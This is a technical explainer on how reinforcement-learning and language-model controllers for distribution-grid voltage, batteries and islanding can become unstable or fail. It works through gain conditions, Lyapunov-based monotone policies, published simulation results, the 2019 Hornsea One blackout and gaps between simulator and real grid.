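# How learned controllers for voltage, battery storage and islanding can fail in power grids

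## How grids hold voltage and frequency, and what learned controllers do

A learned controller is a control system whose rule for choosing actions comes from data or simulation rather than being written by an engineer. Most are neural networks. Researchers have built them for power grids to keep voltage within limits, decide when batteries charge and discharge, and manage islanding, in which part of a grid separates from the rest, planned or not, and runs on its own generation.

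Supply in a power grid has to match demand at every moment, and equipment disconnects itself when voltage or frequency strays too far from normal. A software error in a controller can therefore have physical effects within seconds, depending on which equipment it controls and how fast the grid reacts.

### Active power, reactive power and what each one affects

Grids run on alternating current, in which voltage and current swing back and forth 50 or 60 times a second. When the two swing in step, all the power flows from source to load and does useful work. This is called active power, P. Motors, transformers and long lines pull the current out of step with the voltage, and part of the power then flows back and forth without doing any net work. This part is called reactive power, Q. For a voltage V, a current I and an angle φ between them, P = VI cos φ and Q = VI sin φ. The wires have to carry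 the combination of the two, the apparent power S = √(P² + Q²). Reactive power is useful for controlling voltage, because supplying it at some point on the grid raises the voltage there and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

Conventional generators are heavy spinning machines that turn in step with one another, so frequency is the same across a connected grid, even one the size of a continent, apart from brief differences after a disturbance. Frequency reflects the balance between the active power supplied and consumed. If a power station drops out, the remaining machines replace the lost power from their kinetic energy and slow down. Frequency initially falls at a rate of roughly f₀ × ΔP / 2H, where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost share of generation and H the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the spinning machines' stored energy could supply their full rated output.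 With f₀ = 60 Hz, H = 4 seconds and a 2% loss, frequency falls by 0.15 Hz per second. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025), a survey of learned control, gives 59.8 to 60.2 Hz as an example of a safe range. The grid in this example would leave that range in about 1.3 seconds if nothing else responded.

Voltage differs from point to point on a network because it drops as current flows through the lines. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances because high-voltage lines have far more reactance (opposition to changes in current) than resistance, so sending it lowers the voltage along the whole line. A generator 500 km away can therefore help a city's frequency but can do very little for its voltage.

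The usual rule is that voltage should stay within 5% of its rated value everywhere in a distribution network, according to *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021). For a 110 V supply, that means 104.5 to 115.5 V. Engineers divide the voltage by its rated value and write this range as 0.95 to 1.05 per unit (pu).

### The equipment

A tap changer adjusts the ratio of a transformer in small steps to raise or lower the voltage of everything downstream. *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study, models a tap changer with 11 positions spaced 0.6% apart, giving a range of 3% either way. Capacitor banks raise the voltage nearby by supplying reactive power in fixed blocks that are switched on or off. Both devices are mechanical and wear out with use, and the study limits the tap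 changer to four moves a day.

Inverters are the power electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. They can supply or absorb reactive power smoothly and almost instantly. An inverter with rating S that is already delivering active power P has at most √(S² − P²) left for reactive power, and Yang and colleagues let the controller use only a fraction of that, 0.3 on one test feeder and 0.15 on the other. A solar inverter has the least capacity left for reactive power at midday on sunny days, when high solar output raises the voltage and the inverter needs to absorb reactive power to lower it.

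Most inverters today are grid-following, meaning they measure the local voltage and frequency and match both. A grid-forming inverter sets voltage and frequency itself, and an island without spinning generators needs at least one. Batteries add control over active power, which they can supply or absorb for as long as their state of charge (stored energy as a share of capacity) allows.

Protection is separate from these controls. Relays compare measurements with preset limits. When a measurement crosses a limit, the relay trips a breaker, disconnecting the equipment behind it, regardless of the cause. Under grid rules, equipment should also stay connected during a brief dip or spike, which is called ride-through, because a disturbance grows if every solar plant disconnects as soon as it begins.

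### A linear model of a feeder

A distribution feeder is the last stretch of the grid, the lines that fan out from a substation to customers. Most feeders have the shape of a tree, with one path from the substation to each connection point, or bus. Nearly all the theory of learned voltage control rests on one approximate equation for such a tree:

v = v₀ + Rp + Xq

Here v lists the voltages at all the buses, and v₀ is the substation voltage. The list p gives the net active power injected at each bus (generation minus load), and q gives the net reactive power. R and X are tables of sensitivities. The entry of R in row i and column j is how much the voltage at bus i rises for each unit of active power injected at bus j, and X does the same for reactive power. Each entry is the total resistance (for R) or reactance (for X) of the lines shared by the paths from bus i and bus j to the substation.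 Buses far from the substation therefore have the largest entries. Weather and customers determine most of p, so the controller works by adjusting q.

Take a feeder with two buses in a row, A and then B, where each line section has a resistance of 0.03 pu and a reactance of 0.04 pu, and ignore reactive demand. At noon A draws 0.2 pu of active power while solar panels at B inject 1.0 pu. With the substation at 1.00:

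- Voltage at A: 1 + 0.03 × (−0.2) + 0.03 × 1.0 = 1.024
- Voltage at B: 1 + 0.03 × (−0.2) + 0.06 × 1.0 = 1.054

B is over the limit. If its inverter absorbs 0.2 pu of reactive power, voltage at B falls by 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016, to 1.038. Voltage at A also falls, by 0.008, even though nobody adjusted anything there. After sunset, B draws 0.5 pu, and its voltage without any reactive power would be 0.964. If the inverter kept its noon setting, it would lower that voltage to 0.948, which is below the lower limit. Volt-var control adjusts the setting as conditions change. Many feeders have little communication, so each inverter often has to do this using only its own voltage reading.

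The equation is linear because it leaves out a term in the full feeder equations for line losses, which grow with the square of the current. *Optimal Distributed Feedback Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (2018) sets that term to zero, and *Two-Timescale Voltage Control in Distribution Grids Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) drops it on the grounds that it is small compared with the power flows. The approximation is fair on a lightly loaded feeder but less accurate when the feeder is under stress.

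The linear approximation also weakens what anyone can prove. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) derives conditions under which voltages settle from any starting point in the linear model. On the real, nonlinear feeder, the same conditions guarantee only that voltages settle if they start close enough to their resting values, without specifying how close. *Data-Driven Successive Linearization for Optimal Voltage Control* (2026) instead rebuilds the linear model from data repeatedly as conditions change. R and X also depend on topology, meaning which lines and switches are currently connected, so opening one switch makes some of their entries wrong.

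### Time scales

| Time scale | What acts |
|---|---|
| Milliseconds to tenths of a second | Protection relays and breakers; the fast internal loops of inverters |
| Seconds | Inertia, then generators and batteries that respond automatically to frequency |
| Tens of seconds to minutes | Central signals that restore frequency; tap changers on local automatic control |
| Minutes to an hour | Dispatch of generators and batteries; updated inverter settings |
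| Hours to a day or more | Plant and battery schedules; plans for tap changers and capacitor banks |

Learned controllers are used at most of these levels. Jin classes frequency control as a real-time task, volt-var control as a task of minutes to hours, and energy management, which includes storage, as a task of minutes to days. The levels also depend on each other. In *Two-Timescale Voltage Control in Distribution Grids Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a learned policy chooses the capacitor settings on the slow timescale, and the inverters then adjust moment by moment to get the best result those settings allow.

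Human operators can act on the timescales at the bottom of the table but hardly at all on those at the top. *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026), from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce North American reliability standards, describes a recent alert about conventional equipment, in this case computing loads such as data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) issued the alert after observing large drops in load and strong oscillations that developed within seconds and left little or no time for a real-time response.

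### Posing a control task for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy, the function that turns measurements into actions, by trial and error. The designer chooses a state (the measurements that go into the policy), an action (the settings that come out) and a reward (a number that scores the result). Training also needs a simulator to compute how the grid would respond, because nobody wants a half-trained policy experimenting on customers. At each step the policy outputs an action, the simulator solves the power-flow equations and returns new measurements and a reward, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that scored well. The aim is to maximise the expected value of

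r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The inverter controller of Yang and colleagues is a typical example of volt-var control. Its state contains the load, solar output and voltage at the buses, and the current positions of the tap changer and capacitors. Its action sets the reactive power of every controllable solar inverter, and its reward is the negative of the average distance between the bus voltages and the reference value. The simulator uses a year of solar and load data in 15-minute steps, and the policy first trains on 1,500 simulated days for a 33-bus feeder.

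That reward doesn't include the 0.95 to 1.05 limits. If one of the 33 buses is at 1.06 and the others are at exactly 1.00, the score is −0.06/33, or about −0.0018. If every bus is at 1.01, which is within the limits, the score is −0.01, which is worse. The first pattern is unlikely in practice because neighbouring voltages move together, but the formula does rank a violation above a small deviation shared by every bus. Designers can add the limits as constraints. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) sorts published voltage controllers by whether their limits are hard, applying at every step, or soft, applying to a total over time and allowing some violations by design.

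Batteries pose a different problem because each action uses up stored energy or spare capacity that later actions need. Jin therefore includes the state of charge in the state and the storage schedule among the actions. Consider a 4 MWh battery that can charge or discharge at up to 1 MW and loses 5% of the energy each way. The state might hold the state of charge, the hour, the price and a demand forecast; the action is a power between −1 and +1 MW; and the reward is the money earned, perhaps minus a cost for wear. The simulator must also update the state of charge after each action. For example, fifteen minutes of charging at full power adds 0.95 × 0.25 / 4, or 5.9 percentage points.

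If the battery buys 1 MWh at $20 around noon and sells the 0.90 MWh left after losses at $80 eight hours later, it earns $72, so the trade is profitable. With γ = 0.9, the value in the volt-var study, the sale 32 steps later is discounted to 0.9³² of its worth, about $2.50, against a cost of $20 today. A policy trained that way would learn never to charge for the evening. With γ = 0.99, the sale counts for $52 and the policy charges. A γ of 0.9 works in the volt-var study because an inverter's reactive setting at noon doesn't limit its setting at eight. A designer who reused 0.9 for a battery would get a controller that leaves it empty at the evening peak, even if the code had no bugs.

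### A language model for the day ahead

In their 2026 proposal, Yang and colleagues pair their inverter policy with a large language model, Qwen-Plus, which schedules tap changers and capacitors a day in advance. At that point the operator has only hourly regional forecasts and a set of rules written in ordinary language, such as a cap on daily tap movements. The prompt describes the feeder, the rules and the forecast, and includes the most similar day from a library of past days, with the actions taken and the resulting voltages. Ordinary code extracts the schedule from the model's output, checks it against the rules and prompts the model again if the check fails. During training, the model also receives the simulated voltages and revises its schedule up to three times, and the best version can be added to the library. The RL inverter policy is first trained with random tap and capacitor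 positions, then trained further on the language model's schedules.

The team tested the trained system on 75 simulated days per feeder. The table gives the share of bus voltages outside the limits.

| Method | 33-bus feeder | 141-bus feeder |
|---|---|---|
| No active control | 10.7% | 3.74% |
| Language-model schedule only | 1.21% | 0.135% |
| RL inverter control only | 0.037% | 1.46% |
| Both together | 0.003% | 0.016% |
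| RL for both stages | 3.24% | 2.89% |

The combination does best on both feeders, but which half contributes more differs between them, probably in part because the inverters on the larger feeder could use a smaller fraction of their spare capacity. The comparison with pure RL deserves less weight because that baseline barely improved in training. On the 141-bus feeder, its average voltage deviation (0.0230 pu) was worse than with no active control at all (0.0216 pu). The team also didn't run a conventional optimisation program on the same scheduling task, which is the baseline a utility would want to see beaten. The forecast errors were random 5% noise, whereas real forecasts tend to miss in the same direction for hours.

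### How much authority the software has

The same trained policy can be close to harmless or quite dangerous depending on where its output goes. An offline study tool runs apart from the live grid, for example to screen requests for new connections, and engineers have time to check its plans for mistakes. In advisory use, software gives a forecast or recommendation to a control-room operator, who decides what to do. In a closed loop, the output goes to the equipment without a person approving each action. The controller then changes the voltages that it measures next, so a badly tuned one can destabilise its own feedback loop. In the hybrid design, a person could review the language model's schedule hours before it takes effect. The inverter settings come out in milliseconds, and waiting for a person to approve each one would lose the benefit of that speed.

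Grid bodies mostly report using learned models for forecasting and advice. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that it uses learned models to forecast the state of charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible loads, from two hours to a week ahead. It is also developing a tool to find the faulty input data behind odd market prices. Voltage control, frequency control and battery optimisation by reinforcement learning appear only in a table of possible uses, as does detecting islanding with a clustering method. ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to models whose decisions are hard to explain, and it puts repairing incomplete and scattered data first among its tasks.

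Other organisations take a similar view. PJM (2024), which operates a large regional grid in the eastern United States, sees enormous potential in AI but warns that it will take time to realise. From 2022 to 2024, a working group of CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, studied AI with the operator in mind and hoped it would help with data overload and mental strain in the control room. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for AI tools that speed up connection studies, support operators in real time and manage grid operations. Of these, only the tools that manage grid operations could involve closed-loop control.

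However, ERCOT and PJM run transmission systems and markets, while most of the voltage controllers described above are for distribution feeders, which local utilities run. ERCOT and PJM's caution is therefore weak evidence about what happens on distribution feeders, and learned voltage control has been deployed elsewhere, including in China's Jiangsu province. Still, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Operations* (2025), a tutorial for newcomers, finds that RL algorithms need extensive customisation before they work on power-system problems, and that researchers have had trouble reproducing one another's results.

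## How a learned voltage controller can destabilise its own feedback loop

If a closed-loop voltage controller reacts too strongly, each correction overshoots and leaves a bigger error than the one it was correcting. This can happen even when the measurements are accurate, the equipment works and the grid is identical to the training simulator, because the instability comes from how strongly the learned policy responds to voltage errors.

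### The gain condition

Consider one inverter that reads its local voltage v at regular intervals and adjusts its reactive power q after each reading:

q(k+1) = q(k) − g(v(k) − 1)

Here k counts the readings, the target voltage is 1 pu, and g is the gain, meaning how strongly the output changes for a given change in the measurement. Let x be the rise in local voltage for each unit of reactive power. If load and solar output stay constant, the voltage changes only because q does:

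v(k+1) = v(k) + x(q(k+1) − q(k)) = v(k) − gx(v(k) − 1)

Subtracting 1 from both sides, and writing e for the voltage error v − 1, gives

e(k+1) = (1 − gx) e(k)

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − gx. The error shrinks only if that multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so gx has to lie between 0 and 2. The table shows what happens on a weak line with x = 0.2 when the voltage starts 5% too high.

| Gain g | gx | Multiplier | Error at successive readings (pu) |
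|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.050, 0.040, 0.032, 0.026 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.050, 0, 0, 0 |
| 9 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.050, −0.040, 0.032, −0.026 |
| 11 | 2.2 | −1.2 | 0.050, −0.060, 0.072, −0.086 |

At g = 9 the inverter overcorrects every time, but the swings shrink. At g = 11 they grow, and by the fifth reading the voltage is 10% too high. If the gain has the wrong sign, the inverter supplies reactive power when the voltage is already high, so the error keeps growing in the same direction.

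The ideal gain in this example is 5 and the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 10, so a twofold error in x is enough to destabilise it. Switching by itself can change x, as the next section explains.

Many inverters use a simpler rule called droop, which sets reactive power directly from the present voltage: q = −g(v − 1). If the error would be d without reactive power, droop settles at an error of d/(1 + gx). With the same step-by-step updates, it is stable only for gx below 1, so stable droop always leaves more than half of the original error. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses the incremental rule because rules of this kind can't bring the voltage back into range after every possible disturbance.

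### Capacity limits

The growth at g = 11 stops when the inverter reaches its reactive power limit, and a steady oscillation follows. Suppose the inverter can supply or absorb at most 0.6 pu, and the voltage would be 1.05 without it. After a few steps, q alternates between −0.60 and +0.17, and the voltage alternates between 0.930 and 1.084. Both voltages are outside the 0.95 to 1.05 range. If the inverter had done nothing, the voltage would have stayed at the upper limit of that range.

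With a smaller inverter, limited to 0.4 pu, the same controller makes the voltage alternate between 0.970 and 1.036 pu. This oscillation does less damage but is harder to detect. Yang and colleagues scored their controllers by the share of bus voltages outside the limits, so this one would get a perfect score even though the voltage jumps by almost 7% at every update.

### Steep regions in a neural network

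A neural network's gain at any voltage is the slope of its policy there, so the gain can be low over most of the voltage range and very high in one part of it.

Suppose a policy on the same line, with x = 0.2, has a slope of 4 for errors up to 0.04 pu and 40 beyond that. An error of 0.045 pu becomes −0.027 pu after one step and then dies away, but an error of 0.050 pu grows to −0.062 pu and then 0.146 pu. The threshold between the two outcomes is 0.048 pu.

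Average reward is a poor way to detect this instability. Suppose one test run in 200 starts beyond 0.048 and ends in an oscillation of 0.08 pu, while the other runs have an average deviation of 0.002. The overall average rises only from 0.0020 to 0.0024, which could easily come from the random seed used in training. Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* that stability is a worst-case property, so a policy that looks stable on its training data may not be.

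Short training episodes can also hide a slowly growing oscillation. Shi and colleagues trained on episodes of 30 steps and tested on runs of up to 100. An oscillation growing by 2% per step would not double in 30 steps, but would grow about sevenfold in 100.

### Several inverters on one feeder

With several inverters, the number x becomes the matrix X from the linear feeder model, and the gains form a diagonal matrix G. The errors at all the buses then follow

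e(k+1) = (I − XG) e(k)

where I is the identity matrix. For positive gains, the errors die away if every eigenvalue of XG is below 2. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one particular pattern of errors, so the condition is the old one applied to each pattern separately.

For the feeder with buses A and B in the previous section, X has the entries 0.04 and 0.04 in the first row, and 0.04 and 0.08 in the second. If each bus has an inverter with a gain of 22, gx is 22 × 0.04 = 0.88 with only A's inverter running and 22 × 0.08 = 1.76 with only B's. Both cases are stable. With both running, the relevant figure is the gain times the largest eigenvalue of X, which is about 0.105. This gives 2.3, and the voltages swing more and more widely. Testing each inverter alone would miss this instability, which occurs because both inverters correct the same shared rise in voltage.

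The problem gets worse as more inverters are added. If several are so close together that each affects the others' voltage as much as its own, the stability condition applies to the sum of their gains. On a line with x = 0.2, two such inverters with a gain of 2 each have a combined gx of 0.8 and are comfortably stable. Ten have a combined gx of 4, so a policy that worked for years could become unstable after eight more customers buy the same product.

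Optimising a controller tends to use up its stability margin. *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (2025) optimised the slopes of conventional, unlearned inverter rules, subject to a stability condition based on the largest eigenvalue. The voltages settled in a simulation with the full power-flow equations, but raising every slope by 10% made them oscillate until they passed the physical limits of the grid. More restrictive stability conditions generally left more room for error but held the voltage less well. RL training also tends to favour higher gain, and the standard algorithms don't include a stability condition to limit it.

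### Inverters and tap changers that chase each other

A tap changer on automatic control is another feedback loop acting on the same voltage, and its effect adds to that of the inverters. Suppose an inverter with gx = 1 and a tap changer with 0.6% steps both act once a minute, and the voltage is 1.2% low. The inverter raises it by 1.2%, and the tap changer moves up two steps and raises it by another 1.2%, so the voltage is now 1.2% high. A minute later both reverse. Either device alone would have corrected the voltage the first time it acted, but together they behave like a single controller with gx = 2. The tap changer would reach Yang and colleagues' daily limit of four moves in two minutes.

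The usual defence is to make the inverters settle long before the tap changer moves, but the devices can still counteract each other if their voltage targets differ. If the tap changer has a target of 1.02 and an inverter at the same bus has a target of 1.00, every upward tap makes the inverter absorb another 0.03 pu of reactive power (0.006 divided by x = 0.2). After five taps, the tap changer has reached the end of its range and the inverter is using 0.15 pu of its capacity to cancel the tap changer's effect.

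### Monotone policies and the Lyapunov guarantee

Between 2021 and 2023, several groups developed ways to train a policy that can't become unstable, at least in the linear model. Their proofs use a Lyapunov function, a number computed from the system's state that is never negative and keeps falling until the system comes to rest. If such a function exists, the system has to settle, but finding one is often hard. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* cites this difficulty, and the method's trouble handling several complex constraints at once, as reasons for its limited use in power systems.

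For voltage control on a tree-shaped feeder, Shi and colleagues found one explicitly. In their set-up, the policy u(v) sets the rate at which an inverter changes its reactive power, and u is zero while the voltage is within limits. For a single inverter, voltage changes at the rate xu, and the Lyapunov function is

V = ½xu²

As the voltage moves, u changes at the rate u′ × xu, where u′ is the slope of the policy. V therefore changes at the rate

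dV/dt = xu × (u′ × xu) = (xu)² u′

The square is never negative, so V falls whenever the voltage is out of range and u′ is negative. The policy must therefore be monotone, with an output that decreases as voltage rises. With many inverters, V becomes ½uᵀXu and the slopes form a diagonal matrix, but every policy must still slope downwards outside the permitted range. The proof requires X to be positive definite, which holds for any tree-shaped feeder whose lines have positive reactance, so the designer doesn't have to know the actual line data.

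That proof treats time as continuous, whereas real controllers act in steps. The g = 11 controller is perfectly monotone and still unstable. Feng and colleagues therefore derived a condition for controllers that update every ΔT seconds:

−(2/ΔT) X⁻¹ ≺ ∂u/∂v ≺ 0

The symbol ≺ is the matrix version of "less than". For one inverter whose policy has a downward slope s, the condition reduces to 0 < sxΔT < 2, which is the earlier gain condition with g = sΔT. Monotonicity guarantees only the lower bound, because whether the policy meets the upper bound also depends on the feeder and on how often the controller updates.

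Feng and colleagues build only the monotone half into the network. They argue that the upper half usually holds by itself because inverters sample thousands of times a second. Their experiments used one-second steps, and they checked both halves for every trained policy. On their 13-bus feeder, both held as long as the controller updated more often than about once every 1.2 seconds (0.82 times a second). A utility that sends new settings every few seconds couldn't rely on the argument about sampling. One of Shi and colleagues' tests went well with an update every 6 seconds, but their continuous-time proof doesn't cover that case.

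### Building a monotone network

Both groups used a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. For high voltages, the units switch on one after another as voltage rises, and the slope of the curve is the sum of the weights of the units that are on. The design requires this sum to stay positive as each unit switches on, so the curve always rises. For example, weights of 3, 2 and −4 give slopes of 3, 5 and 1. A mirror-image set of units handles low voltages, and a minus sign on the output makes the inverter absorb reactive power when voltage is high. Training can choose only weights that obey this rule, so the policy is monotone throughout training as well as afterwards.

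Capping the same running totals would also enforce the upper half of the condition, but the designer would then need at least a rough upper bound on X.

The network design comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020), which proved that a generator or battery whose response always increases with the local frequency deviation leaves the grid stable near its resting point. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) derived a similar condition for step-by-step voltage control. According to Feng and colleagues, that guarantee holds only near the resting point, whereas theirs holds from any starting voltage.

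### What the proof assumes

The guarantee holds from any starting point, but only for the linear feeder model with a fixed X. Feng and colleagues used the full nonlinear equations in their simulations, and the voltages recovered every time. This is encouraging but isn't a proof. The model also leaves out measurement delay.

The assumption of unlimited reactive power is harder to justify, because the theorem requires the policy's output to grow without limit as the voltage error grows, and no real inverter can do that. *Bridging Transient and Steady-State Performance in Voltage Control* (Feng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) adds capacity limits with a safety filter, which replaces any adjustment that would exceed the inverter's range. The proof requires a bounded monotone policy whose slope stays below a limit set by X and the cost of reactive power. It also assumes a fixed X, a controller at every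 bus, inverters that immediately deliver exactly the requested reactive power, and enough capacity to bring the voltage within limits.

The 2022 guarantee covers only buses that have a controller, of which there are 14 on the 123-bus feeder in that study. It also ensures only that voltages eventually return to the permitted range. It does not limit how long this takes, although protection relays operate on time limits.

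### How the policies performed

Both studies compared their method, Stable-DDPG, with two main baselines. One was a linear policy with a fixed slope outside the permitted voltage range. The other was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard RL algorithm for continuous actions, with no stability constraint. Each test used 500 simulated disturbances and allowed up to 100 steps for recovery. Shi and colleagues used a 56-bus model of a Southern California Edison feeder, and Feng and colleagues used single-phase and three-phase versions of the standard 13-bus and 123-bus test feeders.

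| Feeder | Disturbances where DDPG failed | Linear: steps to recover | Stable-DDPG: steps to recover | DDPG: steps to recover, successful runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56-bus | 30–40% | 48.4 | 32.0 | not reported |
| 13-bus, single-phase | about 4% | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 123-bus, single-phase | about 63% | 41.3 | 32.4 | 29.1 |
| 13-bus, three-phase | 66% | 19.8 | 14.6 | 5.4 |
| 123-bus, three-phase | 57% | 18.2 | 12.7 | 6.1 |

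Stable-DDPG brought the voltage back within limits in every run. It also used less reactive power than the linear policy while doing so, which lowered what the papers call transient cost by 33% on the 56-bus feeder and by about 27% on average in the later study.

Every test of plain DDPG began with a voltage violation, ranging from 5% to 15% in the later study, so the failure rates don't show how often such a policy would fail on an ordinary day. A run counted as a failure if the voltage was still out of range at the end. Some of the failed runs may have oscillated, and others may have got stuck at a voltage where the network's output was close to zero.

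DDPG recovered fastest in the runs where it succeeded. Feng and colleagues see this as a trade-off for stability, since a monotone network has less freedom. That probably explains part of the difference, but the runs where DDPG succeeded may also have been easier. On the single-phase 13-bus feeder, the later study also tested a conventional optimiser that planned 30 steps ahead with the linear model. It recovered in 4.6 steps on average, nearly the same as Stable-DDPG's 4.5, but took 450 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.4 for Stable-DDPG.

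### What has changed since

*Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) loosens the monotone condition by requiring the controllers to satisfy it collectively rather than individually. This gives training more freedom and lets inverters use readings from other buses where communication links exist. The neural networks are built to satisfy the collective condition for any pattern of links. The older results are the special case in which every inverter uses only its own reading.

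*NEO-Grid* (2025) replaces the linear model with a neural network trained to approximate the power-flow equations, and uses the network to choose the settings of inverter rules. It uses the stability constraints derived for the linear model, on the grounds that both models approximate the same physics. These constraints make stability more likely, but the original proof doesn't extend to the neural network.

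Published hardware tests of learned volt-var controllers are hard to find. The 2025 study of communication links tested its controllers on the microgrid of the University of California, San Diego, using operational data from the campus. This shows that the method works with realistic patterns of load and solar output, but not how well it works with the firmware, sensor noise and internal delays of physical inverters.

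### Hornsea and the disturbance of 9 August 2019

In August 2019, the voltage control at the Hornsea One offshore wind farm, which was conventional rather than learned, became unstable and contributed to a large power cut.

At 4:52 pm on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protection equipment cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, as intended. The table is based on the official account, National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). National Grid ESO operated Great Britain's electricity system at the time.

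| Generation lost | MW | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators whose protection reacted to the sudden shift in the voltage wave | 150 | 150 |
| Hornsea One | 737 | 887 |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford gas power station | 244 | 1,131 |
| Small generators whose protection reacted to the rapid fall in frequency | 350 | 1,481 |
| First gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 | 1,691 |
| Second gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 | 1,878 |

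The operator held enough automatic reserve to cover a loss of 1,000 MW. Frequency fell from 50 Hz to 49.1 Hz and began to recover, then dropped to 48.8 Hz after the first gas turbine tripped. At that point an automatic scheme disconnected about 5% of demand, cutting off about 1.1 million customers. The second gas turbine then tripped. Frequency was back to normal within five minutes of the lightning strike, and all customers had power again by 5:37 pm. About 60 trains shut down when frequency fell below 49 Hz, and half needed a technician to restart them. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, the final report of the government's Energy Emergencies Executive Committee, says that rail delays continued into Sunday 11 August.

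Hornsea was the largest single loss. Without that loss, and if the smaller drop in frequency had not disconnected the second group of small generators, the total loss would have been 791 MW, which the reserve could have covered.

When the lightning strike caused a large voltage dip at Hornsea, the wind farm's control system at first responded correctly, injecting reactive power to raise the voltage. Utility Week, summarising what the wind farm's owner, Ørsted, told the regulator, reports that the voltage then passed its 400 kV target and the control system reduced the injection. According to Ørsted's report, as quoted in Watt-Logic's *9 August blackout* (2019), within a few hundred milliseconds the control system responded unexpectedly because of an "insufficiently damped electrical resonance" at a frequency below the grid's 50 Hz, and automatic protection disconnected most of the turbines.

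Energy UK's *Great Britain power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2023) describes the resonance as an oscillation between injecting and absorbing reactive power and says that overcurrent protection cut the output to zero. Swings in reactive power raise the current. For example, a plant that delivers 1.0 pu of active power while its reactive power swings between −0.5 and +0.5 pu reaches an apparent power of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12 pu. If the voltage is also 10% low, the current peaks at 1.24 pu.

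Hornsea and the single-inverter case both involve a feedback loop in which the controller's response sustains the oscillation it should be damping, and in both the problem may appear only under certain conditions. The single-inverter equation doesn't describe Hornsea in detail, however, because a resonance involves energy moving back and forth between parts of the electrical system and can grow even when no single correction overshoots its target.

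The sources disagree about whether there was a warning. According to Energy UK, modelling and physical tests had shown that Hornsea complied with the grid's technical rules, and nothing had indicated that it would respond to a fault in this way. Current±'s *Blackout investigation*, reporting the findings of the energy regulator Ofgem, says that Ørsted's earlier modelling had shown problems with the voltage control system at the full capacity of 1,200 MW, and that Ørsted hadn't shared the results with the system operator. Both accounts could be accurate if the modelling revealed a different symptom, but Ørsted had already scheduled a software update for 13 August to fix the problem, which suggests that it knew the control system had a weakness. The update was installed on 10 August, the day after the power cut.

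## When the grid differs from the simulator the controller was trained on

A voltage controller's stability depends on how much the local voltage rises for each unit of reactive power, and the designer has only an estimate of this. If the estimate is too low, a controller that passed every simulated test can still be unstable on the real feeder. Other simulator errors also affect the policy, because training fits it to the simulated grid.

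Training on the live grid instead would be slow and risky. In *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on snapshots of a Chinese city's grid taken every five minutes, and it did badly on the first 150. On live equipment, that would have meant more than 12 hours of poor voltage control. At that pace, ten thousand attempts, a typical number in this field, would take about five weeks, and few would include a line outage unless somebody caused one on purpose.

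Particle accelerators have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, attributes the gap between simulation and reality to model error, which is present from the start, and to drift, in which the real equipment changes but the simulator doesn't.

### What a simulator can get wrong

Utilities often lack good data on their own distribution lines. Pei, Ye and colleagues, in *Visibility-Enhanced Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Voltage Control*, propose a surrogate model partly because accurate network models are hard to acquire. The effect of an error depends on the gain. With a gain of 9, the loop is stable only while the true x is below 2/9, or about 0.222. If the estimated x is 0.2, an underestimate of about 10% is enough to destabilise the loop.

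Loads are another source of error. A simple simulator assumes each load draws a fixed amount of power, but an electric heater draws less power when the voltage falls. An air conditioner's motor can stall during a deep voltage dip and then draw several times its normal current, most of it reactive, which pulls the voltage down further.

A firmware update to an inverter can change the gain directly. Suppose an inverter can supply reactive power of up to 44% of its rating and reads each command as a percentage of that maximum. If an update makes it read the same command as a percentage of its full rating, every adjustment becomes 2.3 times as large. With the policy unchanged, a loop's gx would rise from 0.9 to 2.05, and the loop would oscillate.

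Rare weather is hard to include because training data usually covers a short period. An extreme day that comes once in ten years has about a 90% chance of being absent from a one-year record like the one Yang and colleagues used. Adding random variation to the data isn't enough to cover such days. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grid Mind, an early RL voltage controller trained on 10,000 cases in which each load varied between 80% and 120% of normal. If the loads varied independently, increases in one place mostly offset decreases in another, and the total load had a standard deviation of only about 5%. A heatwave that raises every load by 20% at once would practically never appear in those cases.

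Passing tests doesn't rule out errors of this kind. By Energy UK's account, Hornsea One's conventional controls had passed theirs.

### How switching can destabilise a controller

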